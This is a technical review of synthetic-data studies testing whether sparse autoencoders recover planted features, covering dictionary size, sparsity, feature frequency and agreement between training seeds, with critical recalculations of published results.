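Plascencia (2026) reports a much less encouraging result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, where none of the 200 SAEs found all 256 features planted in 64 dimensions. The features had strengths between 1 and 2. In the comparison of dictionary sizes, a quarter of them could occur only alongside a parent feature, and about six were active per data point, so the interference estimate √(k/d) was 0.31, about twice its value in 2022. Plascencia trained 20 seeds for each of ten combinations of settings and counted a feature as found if a latent of its own had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it.

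At the same penalty, the effect of doubling J from 256 to 512 was:

| | J = 256 | J = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features found | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Features with a best cosine of at least 0.90 | 15.4 | 34.3 |
| Median best cosine | 0.572 | 0.712 |
| Runs in which two latents matched one feature | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Plascencia calls dictionary size the strongest lever in the experiment, which is true of the number of features found. Even so, a recovered fraction of 0.036 is only about nine features out of 256. For the typical feature, the penalty mattered at least as much. Tripling it at J = 256 raised the median cosine from 0.572 to 0.727, slightly more than doubling the dictionary did. Chance accounts for only about 0.02 of the gain from the larger dictionary.

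These SAEs weren't sparse, with about 78 latents active per data point at J = 256 and 120 at J = 512, while each data point contained about six features. More than 64 active directions can reconstruct almost anything in 64 dimensions, which is why the reconstruction was nearly perfect even though the dictionary was wrong. Training for twice as long at the best penalty barely changed the median cosine (from 0.727 to 0.729). Switching from full-batch training to the usual small random batches also made almost no difference. Plascencia ran all 165 planned combinations with small batches, including three dictionary sizes, and again no SAE recovered the whole dictionary.

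The penalties may have been too weak. Plascencia's loss puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so in the form used here λ ran from 0.0002 to 0.02. The range that worked in 2022 was 0.015 to 0.15, for strengths that averaged 0.5. Strengths that average 1.5 would need penalties three times larger for the same effect, or 0.045 to 0.45, and Plascencia's whole range is below that. But the median cosine fell again at the largest penalty, from 0.727 to 0.584, so a still larger one might not have helped.

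### A benchmark with four features per latent

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead study SAEs with fewer latents than true features. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, plants 16,384 features, and they recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents. They make the common assumption that SAEs on language models are always narrower than the true number of features, and argue that SAEs in a benchmark should be too.

The planted data imitate several properties of language. The features' base probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to a parent-child hierarchy of 128 family trees, in which only one child of the same parent can occur at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose about 16,000 planted features because generating 100 million samples then takes about five minutes, compared with four hours for a million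 features.

They compared five types of SAE, each trained on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds per value. Besides L1 and BatchTopK, the types were:

- JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for activating.
- Matryoshka, which trains a dictionary so that its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents can each rebuild the input on their own, as well as all 4,096 together.
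- Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and the best F1 score for detecting features, even though they explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

No type of SAE came close to perfect detection. The best F1 score was about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. The classifiers had some advantages, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on the 4,096 most common features and tuned a threshold for each one, whereas an SAE latent counted as on whenever its value was above zero. Still, the classifiers' scores show that a simple linear readout can recover most of the feature information in the activations.

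The benchmark doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from having only one latent for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, the correlations, the feature frequencies, the spread of strengths and the depth of the trees, but they kept J at 4,096 throughout, which gives a single point on the size curve, at J = G/4. They say that the mismatch in size encourages latents to mix features, and they regard learning clean features despite it as the goal. A fully correct dictionary of that size would have a GT-MCC of 1 and an MMCS of about 0.35. One in which every latent blended four features equally would have a higher MMCS, about 0.5, so MMCS would be a particularly bad choice here.

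The experiment that comes closest to a curve held G at 16,384 and varied the number of dimensions, d, from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the features overlap. As d decreased, explained variance fell for every SAE type except matching pursuit, for which it rose. The GT-MCC of matching pursuit fell, even though the chance level rises as d shrinks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

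When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the spread of each feature's activation strength, GT-MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE type. Large activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, but the many weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference.

### Growing the planted dictionary

*Beyond SAEs* varies the number of planted features and lets the dictionary grow with it, so that J = G at every point. Its curve shows whether a dictionary of the right size keeps working as the problem gets larger, which is a different question from what happens when J is wrong. The data have 768 dimensions and 60 active features on average. Every SAE saw the same number of data points, one million, five times over. With equally common features, and three seeds per setting, the results for the two basic types were:

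| G = J | Data points containing each feature | GT-MCC, TopK | GT-MCC, L1 | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 19,500 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| 6,144 | 9,800 | 0.810 | 0.970 | 0.646 | 0.633 |
| 9,216 | 6,500 | 0.227 | 0.777 | 0.403 | 0.434 |
| 12,288 | 4,900 | 0.181 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.268 |

The TopK and L1 SAEs both recover almost all the features at the smallest size, and both fail as G grows. TopK fails at a smaller G and more abruptly. At the largest size, its GT-MCC of 0.181 is barely above the chance level of about 0.15, yet it still explains 40% of the variance. The L1 SAE explains less variance at that size but has twice the GT-MCC. Unequal feature frequencies change the value of G at which recovery fails, and lower it for the L1 SAE.

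Interference can't explain the collapse, because k and d are the same in every row. The rows differ in the number of features to learn and how often each one appears. At the largest G, each feature occurs in a quarter as many data points as at the smallest, and the SAE has four times as many directions to fit in the same number of training steps. Each SAE in this experiment processes five million data points, compared with 200 million in the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so longer training might move the collapse to a larger G.

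*Beyond SAEs* proposes a method called ConSDL, which has no encoder. For each data point, it runs an iterative solver to find a sparse code under the current dictionary, re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. It also penalises very similar directions that are active together. ConSDL recovered nearly all the planted features in every setting, including the largest, from the same million data points, so the data were sufficient. This supports the previous section's argument that an SAE's single linear layer is a handicap. However, on activations from a small language model, with 12,288 latents, ConSDL took about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE.

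*Beyond SAEs* also tests the encoder separately by freezing a trained dictionary and recomputing the codes with the iterative solver. At G = 3,072, this raised the correlation between latent values and true strengths from 0.833 to 0.975 for the L1 SAE, and from 0.862 to 0.947 for TopK. The dictionary directions were already nearly perfect at this size, so the remaining error came mostly from the encoder. At G = 12,288, recomputing the codes left the TopK correlation at 0.023. Better codes after training can't make up for features the dictionary never learned, so ConSDL's advantage at that size must come from using better codes during training.

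The paper suggests that this sensitivity to the setting may explain why some synthetic studies report success and others failure. Results differ even for the same type of SAE. Korznikov and colleagues got near-perfect recovery from a TopK SAE with 32 equally common features per dimension, while in *Beyond SAEs*, TopK had failed by 12 features per dimension. The frequency of each feature doesn't explain the difference, since a feature was active in about 0.6% of data points in both experiments. But the number of features active at once was 20 for Korznikov and colleagues and 60 in *Beyond SAEs*, and the length of training relative to dictionary size may also have differed. *Beyond SAEs* keeps the number of active features and the amount of training fixed, so its curve can't show how much either one contributes.

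## Why recovery can fail at the correct dictionary size

An SAE with as many latents as there are planted features can still miss almost all of them. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE matched only three of 3,200 features, even though it had the correct dictionary size and the correct target L0 of 20. They planted 32 features per dimension because SAEs on language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, while earlier synthetic studies typically used about two features per dimension. They also trained three other types of SAE on the same data.

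When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance.

### Whether the hard limit explains TopK's success

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit on sparsity. A TopK SAE can use at most 20 latents on each input, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch. They argue that the stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on a different dictionary.

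They did not test this explanation, and a rough calculation suggests that the hard limit doesn't rule out many dictionaries. Take 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The closest one to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.36, the chance level from earlier, so subtracting its contribution removes about 0.36² ≈ 13% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time on what is left, leaves about

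$$0.87^{20} \approx 0.06$$

of the original. Twenty latents per input from a dictionary that has learned nothing could therefore explain about 90% of the variance, given a good enough method for choosing them. An SAE's encoder chooses less well, but the calculation shows that many wrong dictionaries can obey the hard limit and still reconstruct the data.

The planted data also fit BatchTopK's softer rule better. Each feature switches on independently, so the number of active features varies between data points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. About 44% of data points have more than 20 active features, so TopK has to leave some out, while BatchTopK can use extra latents on those points and fewer elsewhere. If TopK's advantage is real, it probably comes from how training proceeds, since both rules permit the planted dictionary.

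Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Beyond SAEs*, TopK collapsed at a smaller number of features than the L1 SAE, which has no hard limit. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again came first with an MMCS of 0.644 at k = 20, followed by JumpReLU (0.441), BatchTopK (0.322) and Matryoshka (0.309). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, found that Matryoshka came first on the same benchmark.

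The MMCS values are also hard to interpret. With 3,200 latents, the average over all 16,384 planted features could hardly exceed 0.5, so the score must be a different average or the dictionary must have been larger.

Korznikov and colleagues do not report how long they trained the synthetic SAEs or how many seeds they used, so the gap between SAE types could depend on training details. On language-model activations, TopK SAEs with random, frozen directions did about as well as fully trained ones, so they conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. The failure of the other three types is still informative because it occurred with the correct J and L0.

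### Rare features

Real features are not equally common. In a second version of the data, Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's frequency from a range of about 1 in 16 data points to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average number of active features stayed at 20. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, although Matryoshka found somewhat more of the moderately common ones and missed some of the most common.

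All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so that measure could not distinguish an SAE that found 43% of the features from one that found 8%. The distribution of frequencies explains much of this. The table below assumes that an SAE finds the most common features first:

| Share of features found | Rarest feature found | Share of all activations covered |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 in 35 data points | 55% |
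| 43% | 1 in 1,100 data points | 98.6% |

The 57% of features that TopK missed account for only about 1.4% of activations, or one missing feature in every three or four data points, so learning them would barely reduce the loss. TopK's 43% recovery rate is therefore less serious than it sounds if the goal is to explain typical inputs, though it is more worrying if the goal is to find a rare feature.

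Recovery may also fail because there is too little data. Each SAE in *Beyond SAEs* processed five million data points, so a feature that occurs once in 316,000 would appear about 16 times. An SAE cannot be expected to learn the feature's direction from so few examples when 20 other features are usually active alongside it.

Uneven feature frequencies can also help recovery. BatchTopK recovered 0.1% of the features when all were equally common and at least 7% when some were much more common than others. The common features are probably easier to distinguish from the interference because they contribute more to the loss and appear in more training batches.

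### How frequency divides a dictionary that is too small

When J is smaller than G, features compete for latents. To measure how the latents divide among the features, Song and colleagues planted 800 features in 20 dimensions, in 10 clusters of 80, and trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents. For each data point, they picked one cluster at random and switched on eight of its features. The cluster probabilities followed Zipf's law, so the second most common cluster occurred about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

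After training, they paired each latent with a different planted feature using the Hungarian algorithm and counted how many latents each cluster had received. The counts roughly fitted the rule

$$D_i = J\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

where p_i is the probability of cluster i and D_i is its number of latents. An exponent above 1 means that common clusters get more than their proportional share:

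| Cluster, by frequency | Probability | Latents if proportional | Latents by the rule | Latents per planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.341 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 0.47 |
| 2nd | 0.171 | 13.7 | 14.2 | 0.18 |
| 3rd | 0.114 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 0.068 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 10th | 0.034 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

Song and colleagues do not derive the exponent, and a simple model of the loss would predict a smaller one. Suppose that the error on a cluster falls as D^(−c) when it receives more latents, for some positive c. Minimising the total error, Σ p_i D_i^(−c), with a fixed number of latents gives

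$$D_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+c)}$$

and this exponent is always below 1. The higher measured value could mean that a cluster's first few latents are worth little on their own, because eight of its features are always active together. It could also mean that common clusters claim latents early in training, before rare ones have had much influence on the weights.

The matching is noisy because 800 directions share only 20 dimensions. A random latent has a cosine of about 0.67 with its nearest planted feature, and the trained SAEs averaged a GT-MCC of only about 0.74 in a version with equally common clusters. Many latents may therefore be assigned to a cluster by chance. But random matches would give each cluster about eight latents, so the strong tilt towards common clusters comes from training.

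From this rule, Song and colleagues argue that a dictionary too small overall may still be large enough for its commonest clusters, which could even have latents to spare. Their own experiment doesn't support that. The commonest cluster has fewer than half as many latents as features, and making the frequencies more unequal doesn't close the gap:

| Zipf exponent | Fitted β | Latents for the commonest cluster | Latents per planted feature |
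|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.343 | 36 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1.455 | 43 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 52 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 1.256 | 61 | 0.76 |

No cluster could receive a surplus of latents. The whole dictionary had 80 latents, as many as one cluster has features, and one-to-one matching cannot assign a cluster more latents than it has features.

The claim is more plausible for their larger experiment, which has 50,000 clusters of eight features each and dictionaries of 80 to 10,000 latents. If the rule with β = 1.4 still holds there, the most common cluster would get about 6 latents at J = 80, 12 at J = 160, 76 at J = 1,000 and 764 at J = 10,000. The number of clusters with at least eight latents would rise from none to about 3, 22 and 128, so even the largest dictionary would cover only about one cluster in 400. Song and colleagues fitted the rule to ten clusters and one dictionary size, and nobody has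 checked it at this scale.

Another problem with that experiment is that all the features of a cluster are always active together, because each cluster has eight features and each data point activates eight. If their strengths are independent Gaussian numbers, as in the basic version of the data, many different sets of eight directions would produce the same distribution of activations. An SAE could learn the space that a common cluster occupies, but it could not determine the planted directions within that space from the data, however many latents the cluster received.

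### The number of active latents

Recovery can also fail when J is right but the sparsity is wrong. Song and colleagues tested this with 40 planted features, 40 latents and eight active features per data point, training TopK SAEs with k from 2 to 16. GT-MCC peaked at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it, since an SAE with too small a k had to merge features or leave some out. When k was too large, the SAE could represent every active feature but could also learn near-duplicates. The researchers therefore recommend setting k slightly high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess.

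The spark condition needs at least 16 dimensions for eight active features, so it could not hold in this experiment, which had only eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can rebuild any activation in eight dimensions. The peak at the correct k is encouraging, but in such a small space it is weak evidence for a general rule about SAEs.

None of the L1 SAEs that Plascencia trained recovered the full dictionary. They activated far too many latents, making their codes 10 to 28 times denser than the planted ones. The median best cosine per feature averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, against a chance level of about 0.35, so training had moved the latents towards the features but left them well short. Across the 200 SAEs, only 215 of a possible 51,200 feature matches met the 0.95 criterion, and 156 SAEs had no matches.

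Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The experiment was designed to find a different failure, in which SAEs merge nested features (a parent and its child). When this merging happens is an open problem in a research agenda on superposition. The agenda includes a proof that, for a single pair, the best dictionary under ideal sparse coding has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, so no latent represents the child alone. Plascencia found no such merges, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. However, a latent counted as merged only if it was almost exactly a combination of two features, so a blend of five would not count, and poorly aligned latents are likely to be blends of many.

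The SAEs also failed when no features were nested, so nesting does not explain the failure. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because without nesting each feature appeared in about 8,200 of the 262,144 training points. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether nesting makes recovery harder. Nesting also makes the child feature rarer, from 1 in 32 data points to 1 in 1,024, so the effect of dependence can't be separated from that of frequency. In the main experiment, Plascencia varied the share of nested features only at the strongest penalty, where recovery was poor anyway, with a median cosine of 0.58 with no nesting and 0.47 with every feature nested.

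The 200 SAEs cover ten of the 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size in the planned grid. Nine of the ten have J = G = 256. None of the 20 seeds per combination succeeded, so the true success rate for any one combination could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Pooling all 200 SAEs lowers this bound to 1.5%, but only if every combination has the same chance of success. All the SAEs shared one random draw of the planted features.

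Among the 3,300 SAEs that Plascencia trained with small batches across the whole grid, the best combination of settings matched only 4.6% of the features on average. One third of these SAEs had 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features. The consistent failure of the others is good evidence that L1 SAEs fail at these penalties, which were probably too weak, as discussed earlier, but it is not evidence that SAEs of the correct size generally fail.

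### Matched latents that never activate

In all these counts, a latent matches a planted feature if the cosine between its decoder direction and the feature is high enough. The required cosine is 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) for Korznikov and colleagues, 0.95 (about 18 degrees) for Plascencia and 0.90 (about 26 degrees) in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. At Plascencia's best penalty with J = 256, about 23 features had a cosine of at least 0.90, but only about one met the 0.95 criterion.

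The third study also tests whether a matched latent does anything. Its author trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten. The author then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, so J was almost six times the number of represented features. On average, fewer than two features were active at once. The results for the TopK SAEs, averaged over three seeds, were:

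| k | Reconstruction error | Features with a match at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. It matched about 11% of them at this threshold, which is about what 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match by chance.

For each of the 22 features, the causal test measured how the network's output changed after ablating the matched latent, which removes its contribution, and after steering it, which adds to that contribution. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. This happened for 2 of the 22 in a well-trained SAE. One of the inactive latents had a cosine of 0.9998 with its feature.

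*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* identifies two causes. The first is the competition for TopK slots described earlier, which mainly affects the degraded SAE. The second is that the network stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The matching used the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent for one member of a pair also counted as a perfect match for the other, even though the encoder activates it only for the first. In five such pairs, steering through the latent still controlled the second feature precisely, although the latent would be useless for detecting that feature.

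The count of 17 out of 22 is weak evidence about SAEs in general because it comes from one small network and an SAE that was known to be poor. In the table, only the SAE with k = 4 matched all 22 features at 0.90, so some of the degraded SAE's matches were probably weak to begin with. Opposite pairs should also be rarer in planted data with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost never close to opposite. The signed cosine that Korznikov and colleagues use would exclude those false matches, but GT-MCC would count them because it takes the absolute value.

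The author also ran the test on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent. One of those latents never activated for its concept, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. A handful of latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A score that lets one latent match several concepts, such as MMCS, would count each of those matches separately.

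## Agreement between training seeds on planted data

On a real language model, researchers can't compare learned features with the true ones, so they rely on agreement between seeds, as measured by PW-MCC. On planted data, they can also compute GT-MCC to check whether seeds that agree have found the true features.

Song and colleagues ran this check with five seeds each for a matched, a redundant and a compressive dictionary. The seeds changed only the initial weights, and the TopK SAEs always used the planted k. The table compares their final scores with rough estimates for random dictionaries under the same one-to-one matching.

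| Case | G | J | k | d | GT-MCC | By chance | PW-MCC | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, TopK | 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | similar | 0.61 |
| Matched, L1 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.61 | similar | 0.61 |
| Redundant, TopK | 80 | 160 | 8 | probably 20 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Compressive, TopK | 800 | 80 | 8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The chance estimates use absolute cosines, as the definition of MCC does, and they depend heavily on d. Song and colleagues do not state d for the last two cases. The compressive case probably used d = 20, because an experiment in their appendix with the same G, J and k did, and its scores of 0.742 and 0.621 are almost the same as those of the compressive case. The redundant case is less certain, but 20 is the best guess because the other experiments in that appendix with clustered features also use 20 dimensions.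 It is unlikely to have used the 8 dimensions of the matched case, because two random dictionaries of 160 directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.81, more than the trained SAEs did.

### Scores near the chance level

The TopK SAEs clearly succeeded in the matched case, but the L1 SAEs ended with about the same score as a random dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, adds that the L1 score peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63, so the L1 SAEs lost most of what they had gained over a random dictionary.

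PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training for both types of SAE, and Song and colleagues take this as evidence that PW-MCC can replace GT-MCC when the true features are unknown. The TopK result supports them, but the final L1 scores are weak evidence. When J = G, two unrelated dictionaries agree with each other just as well as either agrees with the planted one, so both scores would end up near 0.61 even if training had no effect.

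Song and colleagues say that both scores fall in the compressive case because 80 latents can't represent 800 features. But GT-MCC is only 0.08 above chance there, and PW-MCC only 0.07. The gap between the two scores is also mostly due to chance, which alone would produce a gap of 0.14, compared with the measured 0.15. GT-MCC matches each latent to one of 800 planted features, while PW-MCC matches it to one of only 80 latents, and a larger pool gives better accidental matches.

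The redundant and compressive cases differ in both G and J, so their scores don't show the effect of dictionary size alone. The peer-reviewed version says the two panels are not a direct comparison.

### What the surplus latents do

In the redundant case, the SAEs recovered the 80 planted features well, yet different seeds agreed on only 0.77. GT-MCC averages over 80 pairs, one for each planted feature, whereas PW-MCC averages over all 160 latents. If the 80 latents that match planted features agree across seeds at 0.95, the other 80 must average

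$$\frac{160 \times 0.77 - 80 \times 0.95}{80} \approx 0.59$$

This number is calculated from the two published averages; Song and colleagues did not measure it. It is approximate, because two latents that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same planted feature need not have a cosine of 0.95 with each other. If their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and the surplus latents then agree at 0.64 on average. Two sets of 80 random directions in 20 dimensions would agree at about 0.53, so the surplus latents agree only slightly better than chance.

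Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to what they call selection ambiguity. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can fit the same feature almost equally well, so small differences between runs can change which one the Hungarian algorithm picks.

An unstable choice cannot lower the score by itself, though. PW-MCC is the highest average similarity that any pairing achieves, so switching between two almost equally good pairings barely changes it. PW-MCC is also computed without the planted features, so it doesn't depend on which of several good latents would be matched to a feature in GT-MCC. The score drops only when a latent in one run has no close partner in the other.

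Duplicates can cause that, but only if the two runs duplicate different features. Suppose one run has three copies of feature A and one of feature B, and the other run has the reverse. Two copies of A must then pair with two copies of B. If both runs had two copies of everything, each copy would have a partner and PW-MCC would stay high. A rough calculation for d = 20 gives the following scores:

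| The 80 surplus latents | PW-MCC if good latents agree at 0.95 | PW-MCC if good latents agree at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the same features in every run | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Duplicate features at random in each run | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Point in random directions | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The measured 0.77 lies between the last two rows, so the surplus latents could be mostly random duplicates, mostly noise, or a mixture of the two. Noise is plausible because Song and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs without the loss term that revives dead latents. A latent that dies early stays close to its random starting direction, which differs from seed to seed.

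Their other evidence suggests some duplication. In their plots, the number of latents that closely matched a planted feature was well above the number of planted features. The captions of these plots give G = 40 where the text gives 80, so the plots may come from a different run. They also measured the overlap, within one run, between the latents paired with planted features and an equal number of latents that agreed best with another run. If the surplus latents were pure noise, the two groups would be nearly the same. The overlap rose during training, but Song and colleagues say that perfect consistency remained hard to reach.

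Under either explanation, every seed can find the same 80 latents even when the PW-MCC for the whole dictionary is 0.77. The distribution of similarities over individual pairs would be more useful than this average, because latents that recur across seeds are good candidates for planted features. Repeated seeds could therefore help pick the real features out of an oversized dictionary, a problem the theory leaves open.

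### Planted features that share a plane

Seeds can also disagree about particular features because of how those features are arranged. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty are generic, meaning they point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in one two-dimensional plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features, each at strength 1.

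The researchers trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Latents for the generic features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the planted directions almost perfectly. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and matched the planted directions poorly. The same split appeared when they changed k and the number of dimensions that the 20 features shared. They built the model to explain a similar split among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2.

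Many good dictionaries exist for a plane because any two non-parallel directions in it can be combined to reach every point. Any three directions in the plane are therefore linearly dependent, which breaks the spark condition. For example, if two features in the plane point at 20° and 100° and are both active at strength 1, their sum has length 1.53 and points at 60°. A single latent at 60° reconstructs this sum exactly, although no planted feature has that direction.

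More generally, three latents spaced 120° apart can reconstruct every point in the plane with non-negative strengths, using at most two latents at a time. Rotating all three together by any angle gives another dictionary with the same reconstruction error, so the starting weights determine which one the autoencoder learns.

The planted features do keep a small advantage. Among the eight features active in a data point, the number from the plane varies:

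| Active features from the plane | Share of data points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 or more | 50% |

When exactly one of the planted features in the plane is active, the three-latent dictionary usually needs two latents to rebuild it, which leaves one latent too few for the seven generic features. A dictionary with 20 latents spread evenly around the plane would avoid most of this problem. At any rotation, each planted feature in the plane would have a latent within 9° that could rebuild it alone with a squared error of at most 2.4%. The loss would therefore be nearly the same for the planted directions and their rotated versions.

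But rotation within the plane doesn't fully explain the reappearance rate of a quarter. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, a latent in the plane matches any direction within about 46° on either side, or about a quarter of the circle, so four evenly spaced latents would match every direction in the plane. If all 20 latents lay in the plane in every run, almost every one would reappear regardless of rotation.

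A likelier explanation is that the SAEs used only a few latents for the plane, since three or four are enough, and that many of the others pointed partly or wholly elsewhere. The dictionary would then be redundant in the plane, with more latents than the data require there. This is compatible with the published geometry, in which the latents for the plane together filled fewer dimensions than those for the generic features, and the space they filled agreed across seeds better than random spaces do. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same region and divide it differently, but 0.25 does not measure how much their latents rotate within it.

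The planted directions were still present in the data. The researchers selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, which should leave something close to a single planted feature from the plane. They grouped these remainders into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable directions with the cluster centres, which were much closer to the planted directions. This worked because every strength was 1, so each feature appeared as a distinct point. With varying strengths, the points would spread into lines that are harder to separate.

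The method also requires knowing how many features the plane contains. When the researchers froze the corrected directions and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve, so reconstruction alone would give a user no reason to prefer the correct dictionary.

PW-MCC compares individual directions, so it can fall when training runs with different seeds find the same plane but divide it differently. Song and colleagues list agreement between subspaces as a broader kind of consistency that future work could measure.

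### Common and rare features

Song and colleagues also measured agreement between seeds for individual latents. In their experiment with ten clusters of features, latents that activated more often tended to have closer matches in the other run. The trend was clearest when the cluster frequencies were moderately unequal (Zipf exponents of 1.0 and 1.1). It weakened at an exponent of 1.5 and nearly vanished at 2.0.

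In their larger experiment, with 50,000 clusters of eight features in 20 dimensions, frequency and agreement were weakly related at 80 or 160 latents, moderately at 1,000 and strongly at 10,000. They attribute this to larger dictionaries giving more of the clusters enough latents to represent their features consistently.

That experiment can't show that the consistent latents were correct, because its data do not determine the individual directions within a cluster. A latent that two seeds both produce for a common cluster is therefore not a recovered feature.

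One possible reason for the agreement is that many latents crowd into a small space. If the frequency rule from the ten-cluster experiment holds at this scale, the most common cluster would receive about 760 of the 10,000 latents, all in the eight-dimensional space spanned by its features. Two random sets of 760 directions in eight dimensions would agree at about 0.87 by chance. Crowding would not raise agreement for a rare cluster with one latent. Chance agreement for the whole dictionary also rises with its size J, from about 0.53 at 80 latents to 0.74 at 10,000. A fair test would compare each latent's agreement with the level expected by chance given the number of latents around it.

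### PW-MCC as a stand-in for recovery

Song and colleagues argue that PW-MCC is a justifiable proxy for GT-MCC because the two were strongly correlated in their synthetic experiments and PW-MCC served as a "practical lower bound". If the lower bound held in general, a user could train two SAEs on a language model, compare them and conclude that each was at least as close to the true features as the two SAEs were to each other.

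There is a geometric reason to expect this pattern. Suppose that latents w and w′ from two seeds both have cosine c with the same planted feature f. Each is then a mixture of f and an error at right angles to it:

$$w = c\,f + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e, \qquad w' = c\,f + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e'$$

where e and e′ have length one. The cosine between the two latents is

$$w \cdot w' = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\rho, \qquad \rho = e \cdot e'$$

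If the errors are unrelated, ρ is close to 0 and the latents agree at c², which is below c. But if both seeds make the same error, ρ is 1 and they agree perfectly, however far they are from f. The agreement exceeds c whenever ρ is greater than c/(1 + c), which is about 0.49 for c = 0.95. The lower bound therefore depends on seeds making different errors. They did in Song and colleagues' experiments, but no theorem guarantees it.

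Errors coincide when the loss itself prefers a wrong dictionary. Take two planted features at right angles, a parent f₁ = (1, 0) and a child f₂ = (0, 1), where the child occurs only alongside the parent and at the same strength. Half of the data points are multiples of (1, 0) and the other half are multiples of (1, 1). Train a TopK SAE with two latents, k = 1 and no offsets. It can reach zero error with the following dictionary, in which the encoder reuses the decoder's directions:

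| Latent | Direction | Value on (1, 0) | Value on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | **1** | 1 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | **1.41** |

With k = 1, only the latent with the larger value in each column (in bold) is active, and it reconstructs that data point exactly. No other pair of directions can do this, because each kind of data point must have a latent parallel to it. Every seed that reaches zero error therefore ends with these two directions, and PW-MCC is 1. GT-MCC is only (1 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.85, because latent 2 blends parent and child, and no latent represents the child alone.

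Neither reconstruction error nor agreement between seeds would reveal this mistake. The example depends on nested features and on a k that is too low for data points with both features. Nobody knows how often SAEs make this mistake in practice. Plascencia's search for merged pairs doesn't show how often it happens, because those SAEs failed to recover the features at all.

A low PW-MCC can be just as misleading. If each seed of an SAE with 80 latents exactly learned its own random selection of 80 out of 800 equally common features, two seeds would share about eight features. Their other latents would agree only by chance, so PW-MCC would be about 0.57 even though GT-MCC was 1 for every seed. Song and colleagues got a PW-MCC of 0.60 in their compressive case, where GT-MCC was far below 1. They could not have determined from PW-MCC alone whether the seeds had learned different real features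 or different blends.

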